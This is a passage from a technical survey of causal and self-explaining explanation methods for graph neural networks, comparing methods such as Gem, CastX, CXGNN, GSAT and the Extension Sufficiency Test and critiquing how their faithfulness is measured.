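Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced Gem, which they present as the first attempt to explain GNNs from a causal perspective. It uses a definition by the economist Clive Granger. A variable $x$ Granger-causes $y$ if one can predict $y$ better with all available information than with everything except $x$. Gem deletes one edge $e$ from the graph $G$, runs the trained GNN again and measures how much the loss rises:

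$$\Delta_e = L\big(y, f(G \setminus e)\big) - L\big(y, f(G)\big)$$

$L$ is the loss used to train the GNN, usually cross-entropy, and $y$ is the true class.

Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a 90% probability of being mutagenic. If the molecule is mutagenic, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$. If deleting a nitrogen–oxygen bond lowers the probability to 60%, the loss becomes $-\ln 0.6 = 0.511$, and the bond's score is the increase, 0.405. The last column of the table shows the scores for the same outputs if the molecule is not mutagenic and the GNN is wrong.

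| Deleted bond | New probability of "mutagenic" | Score if the molecule is mutagenic | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen–oxygen | 60% | 0.405 | −1.386 |
| Carbon–carbon in a ring | 85% | 0.057 | −0.405 |
| Carbon–hydrogen | 92% | −0.022 | 0.223 |

The model's behaviour is the same in both columns, but the ranking is reversed. For a wrong prediction, Gem gives its lowest score to the bond that supports the prediction most. Gem therefore measures effects on the model's output but scores them against the true label. Replacing $y$ with the predicted class would remove the problem.

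Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, object that Granger causality shows only that one variable helps to predict another, not which of them is the cause. This is a fair objection to Granger's test on observed data, but it matters little for Gem, which deletes an edge and reruns a fixed model whose output cannot influence its input.

Gem then selects the edges that score highest in these measurements, applies rules such as requiring a molecule's explanation to be connected, and trains a second network to reproduce the selections from the graph alone. The trained explainer takes 0.5 milliseconds per node on BA-Shapes, compared with 265 for GNNExplainer. But it doesn't query the GNN when it explains a new graph, so it scores that graph's edges by predicting their effects rather than measuring them.

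**Adding edges in sequence.** Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, object that most explainers score each edge independently, although edges often work together. Their method starts with an empty explanation and adds one edge at a time. The effect of adding edge $e_k$ to the edges $G_{k-1}$ already chosen is

$$A(e_k \mid G_{k-1}) = p(\hat y \mid G)\, \ln \frac{p(\hat y \mid G_{k-1} \cup \{e_k\})}{p(\hat y \mid G_{k-1})}.$$

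For one molecule, the network gave "mutagenic" a probability of 0.72 when it saw only a single nitrogen–oxygen bond, and 0.95 when it saw two. The log ratio for adding the second bond is $\ln(0.95/0.72) = 0.28$. Adding a carbon–carbon bond to a nitrogen–carbon bond raised the probability only from 0.31 to 0.35, a log ratio of 0.12.

Trying every edge at every step is slow, so Wang and colleagues train a network by reinforcement learning to choose the next edge. The reward is the effect $A$ plus 1 if the chosen edges already produce the predicted class, and $A$ minus 1 if they don't. When effects are as small as those in the example, the reward depends mostly on whether the explanation is sufficient.

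The two methods give different scores when parts of a graph interact. This happens in the earlier models, which output 0.9 if their condition on a nitro group and a ring holds and 0.2 otherwise. In the table, each part counts as one edge.

| Condition for an output of 0.9 | Gem's scores for the two parts | Effects in the order of addition |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts present | 1.50 and 1.50 | 0, then 1.35 |
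| Either part present | 0 and 0 | 1.35, then 0 |

When either of two parts of the graph is enough for the prediction, Gem misses both causes, while Wang and colleagues, who add edges in sequence, give all the credit to whichever part comes first. Both methods correctly measure the effects of interventions on the model, but their results differ because Gem changes the complete graph and Wang and colleagues change a nearly empty one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nearly empty graphs are unlike the training graphs, which can make their estimates unreliable.

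They also call the nitrogen–carbon bond in their example spurious, because it often occurs next to a nitro group and barely suggests "mutagenic" on its own. Their evidence shows that the bond is not sufficient for the prediction, but testing whether it is a cause would require deleting it from the whole molecule.

### Necessity and sufficiency as one probability

NSEG, the method proposed in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency*, looks for an explanation that is both necessary and sufficient. Let $\xi$ be the event that the input equals the explanation and $\xi^c$ the event that it is something else. NSEG aims to maximise the probability of necessity and sufficiency,

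$$\text{PNS}(\xi) = P\big(Y_{\xi^c} \neq \hat y,\; Y_{\xi} = \hat y\big),$$

where $Y_\xi$ is the prediction that would follow if someone set the input to the explanation. This is the probability that the prediction would be $\hat y$ with the explanation and something else without it. The separate probabilities do not determine the joint one, so NSEG maximises a lower bound:

$$\text{PNS}(\xi) \geq \max\big\{0,\; P(Y_{\xi^c} \neq \hat y) + P(Y_\xi = \hat y) - 1\big\}$$

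The bound is exact if switching from the alternative to the explanation never turns the prediction away from $\hat y$.

In one molecule, the explanation gave "mutagenic" a probability of 0.93. Three alternatives, which changed the edges, the node features or both, gave 0.41, 0.38 and 0.44, an average of 0.41. If these three are typical, the bound is $0.59 + 0.93 - 1 = 0.52$.

The value depends on which alternatives one averages over. Without other knowledge, NSEG assumes that all other subsets of the edges are equally likely. If the only alternative is the graph without the explanation, the bound equals the difference Fid+ − Fid− whenever that difference is positive. Like that difference, the bound does not distinguish a part that works only in combination with others from a part that another can replace. Describing it as a counterfactual probability therefore adds less to the ordinary fidelity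 scores than it may seem to.

It also means that NSEG optimises nearly the same quantity that its paper uses to evaluate it. On the mutagenicity data, its characterization score was 98.6%, compared with 97.9% for CF², an earlier method that balances necessity and sufficiency. On graphs made from images of scenes, NSEG scored 78.8% and GNNExplainer 92.6%. NSEG's paper also reports motif recovery on synthetic graphs, but omits it for the mutagenicity data because only 76% of compounds with an aromatic nitro group, and 53% of those with an aromatic amino group, are mutagenic.

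RACE does not present its necessity and sufficiency scores as a causal probability, and it uses causal language only for data with a known generating process. Claims about the model do not need this restriction, because any effect that deleting an edge has on a GNN's output is causal, wherever the data came from. But the restriction helps prevent readers from assuming that an edge that affects the output also causes the label.

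### One graph or many versions of it

The methods above explain a prediction by its effects in one graph. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *CastX*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, argue that such individual effects are unstable. CastX creates variants of the graph by randomly adding and removing a few edges, while preserving properties such as its connectivity. It then averages the effect of removing an edge over this cohort:

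$$\text{CATE}(e) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, I(G_i \setminus e;\, \hat y) - I(G_i;\, \hat y)\,\big]$$

CATE stands for conditional average treatment effect, and $I$ measures how much information a graph contains about the predicted class. A reinforcement-learning agent uses CATE, with a penalty for high variance, to prune edges one at a time.

In Yu and colleagues' main example, a carbon–carbon bond has an individual effect of 0.35 but a cohort effect of only 0.03. The cohort effect has a p-value of 0.5, meaning that an effect at least this large would arise by chance half the time. They conclude that the bond is spurious and that pruning it is justified.

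However, a trained GNN normally gives the same output each time it receives the same graph. The individual effect of 0.35 is therefore the effect of that deletion in that molecule, with no sampling error. The cohort average measures whether the bond matters across similar graphs. It may be a better guide to the model's general behaviour, but it can be zero even when the bond is a cause of this prediction, just as the average effect of one coin is zero in the XOR example.

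Averaging may also be less stable than the paper suggests. One of its arguments says that the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. But another gives the variance as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one individual effect and $\rho$ is the correlation between the effects in two variants. Variants of one graph are nearly alike, so $\rho$ may be high. With ten variants and $\rho = 0.8$, the variance is still 82% of that of a single effect.

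The statistical test shuffles the outputs from the graphs with and without the edge and checks how often a difference as large arises by chance. Yu and colleagues keep an edge if the p-value is below 0.1. In one molecule, an oxygen–nitrogen bond had a p-value of 0.076, so they would have pruned it at the more common threshold of 0.05. A high p-value doesn't establish that an edge has no effect, because generating enough variants would make even a tiny average effect significant.

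In the experiments, using the cohort average instead of individual effects improved sufficiency slightly. CastX scored 0.95, 0.55 and 0.92 on three datasets, and the version with individual effects scored 0.93, 0.52 and 0.90. The score is the area under a curve that shows how often the explanation alone keeps the prediction as the explanation grows.

### The smallest edit that changes the prediction

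Counterfactual explainers look for the smallest change to a graph that would lead the model to a different prediction:

$$\min_{G'} \; d(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G') \neq f(G)$$

The distance $d$ is often the number of edges added or removed. Any edit that meets the condition is an intervention that changes the output, so the edited parts together are by definition a cause of the prediction. These methods can also find replaceable causes that single deletions miss, because when either of two parts is enough for the prediction, the edit must break both.

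Early counterfactual explainers such as CF-GNNExplainer only remove edges, so they can't show when adding an edge would change the prediction. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) gives the example of a GNN that uses a network of known drug interactions to predict that drugs A and B are safe together. Adding an interaction between A and a third drug, C, might change the prediction to a hypersensitivity reaction. Such networks are incomplete, so that interaction could be real, and a doctor whose patient already takes C would have a reason to investigate.

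Their comparison, from September 2026, covers six explainers, seven datasets for graph classification and four for node classification. It measures the size of the edit and also coverage, which is how often an explainer finds any counterfactual. No explainer was best throughout, and they often traded off edit size, coverage and quality. GIST, which borrows from image style transfer, does well with two classes but makes large edits and cannot control which class results when there are more. D4Explainer, which uses a diffusion model, performs strongly but needs a lot of computation.

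The study also includes a simple baseline that tries every combination of up to two deletions and two additions, about 12 million for a graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges. This search can find very small edits, but Villia and colleagues note that the results are often implausible. Distribution shift is a risk here too, and some recent explainers borrow techniques from adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that fool a model.

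An edit to a graph can change the GNN's prediction without changing the true class, as with advice to loan applicants. CLEAR, one of the methods that Villia and colleagues review, does use a causal model of the data, but they point out that such a model is often unavailable.

### Causal models that rest on assumptions

Two explainers add variables that are not part of the trained GNN, so the defence from direct intervention covers them less well.

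Lin, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *OrphicX*, continue the work on Gem but look for causes among latent factors, the numbers into which an autoencoder compresses a graph. OrphicX divides these factors into a causal group $Z_c$ and a spurious group $Z_s$. In its causal diagram, both groups produce the graph's edges, and the edges and node features $X$ together produce the prediction. Lin and colleagues state that they assume this diagram. They also treat $X$ as a confounder that affects both the generated edges and the prediction, and correct for it by averaging over the node features in the dataset:

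$$P(y \mid do(Z_c)) = \sum_X P(y \mid Z_c, X)\, P(X)$$

OrphicX then maximises the information flow from $Z_c$ to the prediction,

$$I(Z_c \to y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_y P(y \mid do(z)) \log \frac{P(y \mid do(z))}{\bar P(y)}\right],$$

where $z$ ranges over the values of $Z_c$ and $\bar P(y)$ is the average of $P(y \mid do(z))$ over them. If $Z_c$ had two equally likely values that gave "mutagenic" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the flow would be 0.53 bits. If both values gave 0.5, it would be zero. Finally, a decoder turns $Z_c$ into a mask over the edges, and further terms in the loss keep the explanation small and the GNN's output close to the original.

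The correction for $X$ suits questions about the whole dataset better than questions about one molecule. A single molecule's features are known and can stay fixed, whereas the correction's averaging can combine one molecule's bonds with another's atoms.

Lin and colleagues tested the factors by adding random noise to them. The strongest noise lowered the GNN's accuracy on the mutagenicity data from 93.5% to 82.6% when added to the causal factors, but only to 92.6% when added to the spurious factors. This experiment tests causation in the autoencoder and the GNN together. It shows that training concentrated the influence in $Z_c$, but it doesn't show that the edges in the final mask cause the prediction.

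Their other tests check whether the explanation keeps the prediction and whether it recovers known motifs. For the molecules, an expert in biochemical engineering chose carbon rings with certain chemical groups as the motifs. Lin and colleagues justify the choice by noting that 739 of the 933 molecules with these motifs are mutagenic. That figure is evidence that the motifs separate the classes, but not that the GNN uses them.

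**CXGNN** goes further from the trained model. Behnam and Wang call it the first truly causal GNN explainer and describe Gem, OrphicX and the method of Wang and colleagues as merely inspired by causality. For each node $v$, CXGNN builds a causal model whose observed variables are the labels of $v$ and of the nodes near it. Unobserved random variables stand for the effects of nodes and edges. Small neural networks learn how these variables produce the label of $v$, and CXGNN averages their estimates over interventions on the neighbours. It then scores each node by its expressivity,

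$$\text{exp}_v = \sum_{y_v} y_v\, p(y_v),$$

which for labels of 0 and 1 is just the estimated probability that the label is 1. The explanation is the neighbourhood of the highest-scoring node. In a four-node example, the scores for A, B, C and D are 0.241, 0.235, 0.182 and 0.130, so CXGNN selects the model centred on A.

This causal graph is an assumption too, because it treats the edges of the input graph as causal relations. A bond between two atoms doesn't mean that one atom's label causes the other's. The paper's example of an intervention also contains an error. To find the probability that A is 1 when someone sets C to 1, it adds a probability of 0.25 among cases where C is 1 to a probability of 0.33 among cases where C is 0. The calculation shouldn't include the cases where C is 0, and such a sum could exceed 1.

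More importantly, neither of the two published algorithms queries the GNN that CXGNN is meant to explain. CXGNN would therefore give the same explanation for a GNN that relied on the house as for one that relied on the tree-shaped base it is attached to. Behnam and Wang would count the house as correct, because they want the causal relation between the subgraph and the label. So CXGNN searches for causes of the label, although they present it as an explanation of predictions.

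CXGNN's test does not establish that it finds those causes either. CXGNN matched the planted motif exactly in 99.4% of the trees with houses, while none of the six other explainers exceeded 3.8%. But nodes in these synthetic graphs are labeled 1 if they belong to the motif and 0 otherwise, and the training procedure takes those labels as input, so the explainer is given the answer it is tested on finding. On two molecular datasets, its exact-match rate was only about 30%. The rate rose to 67% and 75% when Behnam and Wang also accepted any part that made up at least 60% of the motif.

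### What the methods claim and what their tests measure

| Method | Cause of the prediction or the label | Source of the causal graph | What the main tests measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | Prediction, but scored against the true label | The GNN itself | Whether the explanation keeps the prediction |
| Reinforced Causal Explainer | Prediction | The GNN itself | Whether the explanation keeps the prediction |
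| NSEG | Prediction | The GNN itself | Fid+ and Fid−, and motif recovery |
| CastX | Prediction, averaged over edited graphs | The GNN itself | Whether the explanation keeps the prediction |
| Counterfactual explainers | Prediction | Usually the GNN itself | How often an edit changes the prediction, and its size |
| OrphicX | Prediction, through latent factors | Assumption | Whether the explanation keeps the prediction, motif recovery and noise in the factors |
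| CXGNN | Label, in effect | Assumption | Motif recovery |

Most of these methods are tested by checking whether the explanation keeps the prediction. This check is an intervention, so it is a causal test, but it only tests whether the whole subgraph is sufficient for the prediction. That is true even for Gem, whose scores measure the effect of removing single edges. GNNExplainer is tested the same way, and its objective also rewards sufficiency. The word "causal" therefore doesn't distinguish methods that intervene on the model from those that don't.

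The scores also vary a lot between papers. Gem's five-edge explanations on BA-Shapes kept the prediction in 93.4% of cases in its own paper and in 64.7% in the OrphicX paper. On a dataset of Reddit discussions, the Reinforced Causal Explainer scored 0.901 in its own paper and 0.53 in the CastX paper. These gaps are much larger than the few points by which a new method often beats the previous one, though differences between the trained GNNs may account for part of them.

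### Inputs that cause one another

All the effects so far come from changing some parts of an input while leaving the rest unchanged. But parts of an input can determine one another. In the study of random graphs by Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, for instance, each node's features included its number of connections, so deleting an edge should also change that feature.

Suppose a model's output for a node is twice the node's recorded number of connections minus the number of messages it receives. For a node with ten connections, the output is $20 - 10 = 10$. Deleting one edge but leaving the recorded number at ten gives $20 - 9 = 11$. Lowering the recorded number to nine as well gives $18 - 9 = 9$. The direct effect of the deletion is therefore +1 and its total effect is −1. Both are effects on the prediction, so if an explainer reports only a score for the edge, the reader can't tell which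 one it measured.

Two methods from 2026 address inputs that cause one another, though neither is specifically a GNN explainer. One identifies actual causes (causes of one particular outcome rather than of a general tendency) under structured inputs. The other, Causal Integrated Gradients, adds causal relations among the inputs to Integrated Gradients.

The defence that anyone can intervene on a trained model holds fully for direct effects, but an input's total effect also depends on how the inputs influence one another outside the model. If an input is a count of connections, that relation is simple arithmetic, but biologists would need experiments to discover how the activities of thousands of genes affect one another.

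## Models that predict from a subgraph they select

The causal explainers above all interpret a GNN that somebody has already trained. Self-explaining models instead build the explanation into the prediction. In symbols, an extractor $e$ selects a subgraph $R$ of the input graph $G$, and a classifier $g$ predicts the class from $R$:

$$R = e(G), \qquad f(G) = g(R)$$

In their 2025 paper on faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. They prove that for ordinary GNNs powerful enough to tell all graphs apart, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's class is the whole graph. This explanation is useless because it is the same whatever the model has learned. A model that discards most of the graph before predicting could, in principle, have a small strictly faithful explanation,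 which is one reason to want such a model.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, report a practical problem with post-hoc explainers. After five to ten passes through the mutagenicity data, PGExplainer marked the chemical groups that chemists expect. Further training improved its loss but made it mark those groups less often. Miao, Liu and Li attribute this to overfitting, though the GNN may have relied on other parts of the molecules.

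### What "causal subgraph" means

Wu and colleagues, who built the SPMotif dataset, assume that every graph consists of a causal part $C$ and a remainder $S$. The causal part alone determines the label $Y$. The remainder may still be correlated with the label, because $C$ influences $S$ or because something else influences both. Once $C$ is known, though, $S$ adds nothing:

$$Y \perp S \mid C$$

It follows that the link between $C$ and the label is the same in every environment, where an environment is a source of data with its own patterns. Houses may usually be attached to trees in one collection and to wheels in another, but a graph with a house belongs to the house class in both. In this literature, "causal subgraph" in practice means the part of the graph whose link to the label is stable across environments.

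This notion concerns causes of the label, not causes of the prediction. It also requires assuming that no part of the graph is an effect of the label. Node $c$ in the three-node example is a copy of the label. If it is a copy in every environment, its link to the label is perfectly stable, even though the label causes $c$. The assumption holds for planted motifs but is doubtful for gene activity measured in a tumour.

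### How DIR, CAL and GSAT are trained

**DIR**, short for discovering invariant rationales, is the method that Wu and colleagues propose. They have only one training set, so they create environments by intervention. A GNN scores all the edges, and a fixed share with the highest scores, such as 40%, becomes the proposed causal part. DIR then pairs the causal part of one graph with the leftover parts of others, keeps the first graph's label, and minimises

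$$\mathbb{E}_s[L_s] + \lambda\,\text{Var}_s(L_s),$$

where $L_s$ is the average classification loss when the leftover part is $s$. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards equal accuracy whichever leftover part is used.

Suppose three motifs are equally common, houses usually come with trees, and someone could swap the true bases at will. With the error rate as the loss and $\lambda = 1$, three models compare as follows under the objective.

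| What the model uses | Error with tree, ladder, wheel | Mean | Variance | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the motif | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the base | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The motif, but predicts "house" for any tree | 0.67, 0, 0 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The true bases are unknown in practice, so DIR swaps the part of each graph that the extractor did not select. If the extractor selects the base, the base keeps its original graph's label through every swap. When 90% of motifs in the training graphs have their preferred base, a classifier given only the base is therefore right 90% of the time. This reduces the penalty for selecting the base from 0.67 to about 0.1, and there would be no penalty if every motif had its preferred base.

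On SPMotif at this level of bias, DIR reached 39.9% test accuracy, compared with 33.6% for ordinary training. Without the variance term, it reached 37.1%, so the swapping alone accounts for more than half of the gain. 19% of DIR's five top-ranked edges lay in the motif, compared with 13% for a graph attention network.

**CAL**, or causal attention learning, comes from Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*. It makes two weighted copies of each graph, a causal one and a trivial one. Every node and edge has a weight in each copy, and its two weights sum to 1. The loss has three terms:

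$$L = L_{\text{sup}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{unif}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{caus}}$$

$L_{\text{sup}}$ is the cross-entropy for predicting the true class from the causal copy. $L_{\text{unif}}$ pushes the prediction from the trivial copy towards equal probabilities for all classes. For $L_{\text{caus}}$, CAL adds the vector of one graph's causal copy to the vector of another graph's trivial copy, and the model must still predict the first graph's class.

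The last term imitates a standard correction for confounding called backdoor adjustment:

$$P(Y \mid do(C)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid C, s)\,P(s)$$

Suppose a model gives molecules with a nitro group a 90% probability of being mutagenic if they also have a carbon ring, and 60% if they don't. If 80% of these molecules have a ring, the model's average probability for molecules with a nitro group is 84%. The adjustment formula instead weights the two probabilities by how common rings are among all molecules, so if half of all molecules have a ring, the adjusted value is 75%. In Sui and colleagues' diagram, $Y$ is the model's prediction, but they define $C$ as the feature that reflects the graph's true nature. Their "causal feature" therefore mixes a cause of the prediction with a cause of the label.

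Sui and colleagues tested CAL by training on synthetic graphs in which 90% of houses, but only 10% of the other motifs, were paired with a tree. On unbiased test graphs, CAL raised the accuracy of a GIN from 89.6% to 95.3% and that of a GCN from 86.0% to 93.3%. When the training graphs were unbiased too, the GIN gained only 0.2 points, which suggests that CAL reduced the GIN's use of the tree as a shortcut. The GCN still gained 4.2 points, so more than half of its improvement may be unrelated to shortcuts. They judged the selected subgraphs from pictures and did not score them.

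**GSAT**, or graph stochastic attention, is the method of Miao and colleagues. It gives each edge $e$ a probability $p_e$ and, during training, keeps the edge at random with that probability. The loss is

$$L_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_e \left[p_e \ln\frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e)\ln\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}\right],$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $r$ is typically 0.7. The penalty is zero at $p_e = 0.7$, 0.36 for an edge that always stays and 1.20 for an edge that never does. The model therefore has a reason to make an edge certain only if losing it would hurt accuracy, and the edges with probabilities near 1 form the explanation. The other edges do not disappear. An edge left at the default probability is present in 70% of training passes, and GSAT never removes nodes.

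The penalty approximates a limit on the information that the selected subgraph $G_S$ has about the whole graph $G$. In theory, GSAT maximises $I(G_S; Y) - \beta\,I(G_S; G)$, the subgraph's information about the label $Y$ minus $\beta$ times its information about $G$. Miao and colleagues prove that if some subgraph determines the label through an invertible function, up to independent noise, that subgraph maximises this quantity for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. They conclude that GSAT removes spurious correlations.

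The condition is strict because an invertible function allows only one pattern per class, whereas either a nitro or an amino group can make a molecule mutagenic. Node $c$ also meets the condition, although it does not cause the label. The theorem shows that the right subgraph attains the maximum, but other subgraphs may attain it too.

On SPMotif with the strongest bias, GSAT reached 53.1% accuracy, compared with DIR's 39.9% on the same underlying GNN. A version of GSAT that started from an already trained GIN ranked motif edges above other edges 84% of the time, but it classified only 39.7% of the graphs correctly, when guessing gives 33%. Its classifier could hardly tell apart the motifs its extractor found, so the high motif score is little evidence of how it made its predictions.

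### Why the explanation is supposed to be faithful

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* notes that researchers generally consider built-in explanations more trustworthy than post-hoc ones. The argument is that the classifier receives only the selected subgraph, so the subgraph must contain everything the model relied on.

In many of these models, however, the classifier uses more than the selected subgraph. Suppose the nodes of the graph A–B–C–D have features 1, 2, 0 and 3. The extractor gives A and B a score of 1 and C and D a score of 0.1. The classifier multiplies each feature by its node's score and adds the results, so its output is 1 + 2 + 0 + 0.3 = 3.3. The displayed explanation contains only nodes that score above 0.5, which excludes D, but raising D's feature to 103 raises the output to 13.3.

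Azzolin and colleagues list four ways in which information can leak like this:

- The scores outside the explanation are small but not zero.
- The classifier receives the extractor's internal vectors, which already include messages from the rest of the graph.
- The readout combines all the nodes and not only the selected ones.
- Some layers let distant nodes exchange information directly.

None of the five architectures they examined reliably avoids all four. Restricting the readout to the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of the 15 cases where they thought a small explanation made sense. Setting the remaining scores to exactly zero raised RAGE's faithfulness score from 33 to 46 out of 100 on the BBBP molecules, but it reduced GSAT's accuracy on a motif dataset from 92% to 53%, probably because exact zeros are hard to train with.

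Their main criticism concerns domain-invariant GNNs, which select a stable subgraph to remain accurate on data from new sources. Researchers usually check whether such a model selects the right subgraph, but not whether its predictions depend only on that subgraph. Even if the extractor finds exactly the motif that causes the label, the rest of the graph may still affect the model's predictions. Because the rest of the graph varies between sources, the predictions can then vary too.

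Azzolin and colleagues turn this argument into a bound. The difference between a model's average fit to familiar data and to new data is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\big[k_1\lambda_{\text{topo}} + k_2\lambda_{\text{feat}} + \lambda_{\text{suff}}\big].$$

The first two terms measure how far the selected edges and features are from the true ones, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ reflect how sensitive the model is to such errors. The last term measures how much the output changes when the rest of the graph changes. Each $\lambda$ is the sum of the values for familiar and new data. Finding the right subgraph makes only the first two terms small.

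They also compared LECI, CIGA and GSAT on three synthetic datasets. The difference in fit tended to be smaller for models with a higher combined score for faithfulness and for selecting the right subgraph (correlation −0.83). This agrees with the theory, but the combined score doesn't separate the contribution of faithfulness from that of selecting the right subgraph.

Even if every leak were stopped, the extractor would still read the whole graph. A change outside the explanation can therefore make it select a different subgraph, and the classifier may then predict a different class.

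### Green for red, violet for blue

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of this. Every graph contains some red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. The extractor compares the two numbers, then selects the green node if the label is 0 and the violet node if it is 1. The classifier only has to learn that green means 0 and violet means 1.

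| Red nodes | Blue nodes | Selected node | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Green | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | Violet | 1 |

The model always predicts the correct label, and its classifier receives only the explanation. But the explanation works as a code through which the extractor passes the label to the classifier. The green node is present in every graph, so its presence does not separate the classes, and it played no part in determining the correct label. A user who saw it marked in many graphs with label 0 might conclude that green nodes matter for the task.

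The green node is still a cause of the prediction by the definition used here, because deleting it from the first graph leaves the classifier with no information to use, and it gives each class a probability of 50%. But the explanation omits the red and blue nodes, which determine the answer that the signal conveys.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT, CAL, SMGNN and two related models can all reach the best possible value of their training objectives this way. SMGNN adds a penalty for the share of the graph it selects. The proof assumes that the graph determines the label, and that the extractor gives each node one of two possible scores and selects at least one node. The proof also needs one node per class, each present in every graph, although a more general version allows small subgraphs that appear in only some graphs.

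The penalties on information and size are part of the problem. The graph with seven red and five blue nodes has 14 nodes. The green node is 1/14 of the graph, and the red and blue nodes together are 12/14, so SMGNN's penalty is 12 times as large for selecting the red and blue nodes, which is the more informative explanation. The node version of GSAT's penalty has the same ratio, because each selected node adds the same amount to the penalty and the others add nothing.

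CAL's swaps do not prevent it either. The causal branch can read the signal, while the trivial branch produces a vector of zeros and equal probabilities for both classes. Adding zeros from another graph changes nothing, so all three terms of the loss can reach their minimum. The link between the signal and the label is also stable across environments as long as the extractor counts correctly, so a stable link doesn't guarantee that the selected part is a cause of the label.

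The arbitrary pairs of edges that Huang and colleagues described are the same kind of code. The fixed GNN that GNNExplainer queries has never learned such a code, but a classifier trained together with its extractor can learn one.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Several existing measures would accept the green node as an explanation of the first graph:

- Fid− keeps only the explanation. With no red or blue nodes left, neither colour outnumbers the other, so the model still predicts 0.
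- Fid+ deletes the green node, and the prediction becomes uncertain, which makes the node look necessary.
- The robust version of Fid− deletes edges, but the label depends on the number of nodes of each colour.
- A measure that Azzolin and colleagues call Suf replaces the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph from the same class, which also has at least as many red nodes as blue ones.

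They therefore propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation and looks for the worst result over everything that could remain around it:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $G'$ is any graph that contains the explanation and is contained in the original graph, and $d$ measures the change in output. Checking every such graph would take too long, so the test samples 50. To create each sample, it keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same for each remaining edge outside the explanation. It rejects the explanation if any of the 50 graphs changes the predicted class or, in a task with two classes, makes the prediction highly uncertain.

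In the graph with seven red and five blue nodes, about 19% of random samples contain more blue nodes than red ones, so a test with 50 samples will almost certainly reject the green node. In a graph with 60 red and 20 blue nodes, fewer than two samples in a million would contain more blue nodes than red ones. The full test would reject the green node in both graphs, but the sampled version would almost always accept it in the second.

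Azzolin and colleagues compared EST with older metrics on models trained to give misleading explanations. The table shows the percentage of explanations that each metric rejected, averaged over GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. The digits are images turned into graphs whose nodes are small patches. The reviews have one node per word, plus a comma and a full stop added to every graph.

| Metric | Red and blue nodes | Digits | Mutagenicity | Film reviews |
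|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 19 | 82 | 50 | 36 |
| Fid+ | 21 | 50 | 5 | 24 |
| Robust Fid− | 6 | 99 | 72 | 8 |
| Suf | 2 | 99 | 99 | 11 |
| EST | 48 | 100 | 96 | 55 |

EST is the only metric that never did badly, but on two datasets it missed about half of the misleading explanations, probably in part because 50 samples are too few for lopsided graphs. With more samples, its rejection rate for GSAT on the red and blue nodes rose to about 65%.

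A metric that rejected every explanation would also score high in this table. Azzolin and colleagues therefore tested the metrics on models whose explanations contained all the information that the task requires. EST rejected 1% of these explanations on the red and blue nodes and between 1% and 7% on the digits. Suf rejected at least 76% on the nodes and at least 35% on the digits, so its 99% in the table is weaker evidence that it can tell good explanations from bad ones.

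### What ordinary training produces

The theorem shows that uninformative explanations can be optimal, but training may not find them. To check, Azzolin and colleagues trained the same models with their usual objectives and inspected the explanations. The table leaves out two DIR models that were too inaccurate to analyse.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− | Typical explanation |
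|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100% | 59% | 12% | One red or one blue node |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR | 98% | 70% | 28% | Green or violet node |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 99% | 87% | 54% | Green or violet node |
| Digits | GSAT | 95% | 2.4% | 1.3% | The digit |
| Digits | SMGNN | 87% | 99.5% | 69% | Background patches |
| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 81% | 65% | 51% | Single atoms |
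| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 78% | 75% | 62% | Single atoms |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 84% | 0% | 0% | The whole review |
| Film reviews | DIR | 83% | 50% | 38% | Punctuation and common words |
| Film reviews | SMGNN | 83% | 4% | 2% | Emotional words |

SMGNN and GSAT differ most clearly on the images of digits. SMGNN classified 87% of the images correctly while marking patches of background, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. GSAT marked the digits, and EST rejected 2.4% of its explanations. SMGNN's high rejection rate is unlikely to come from false alarms, because EST rejected few sufficient explanations on the same dataset. SMGNN's scores also ranked patches of the digit above other patches only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance.

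The theorem does not cover DIR. DIR has to keep a fixed share of the graph, which was only 1% in the experiment with red and blue nodes, but it still learned to signal the answer with the green and violet nodes.

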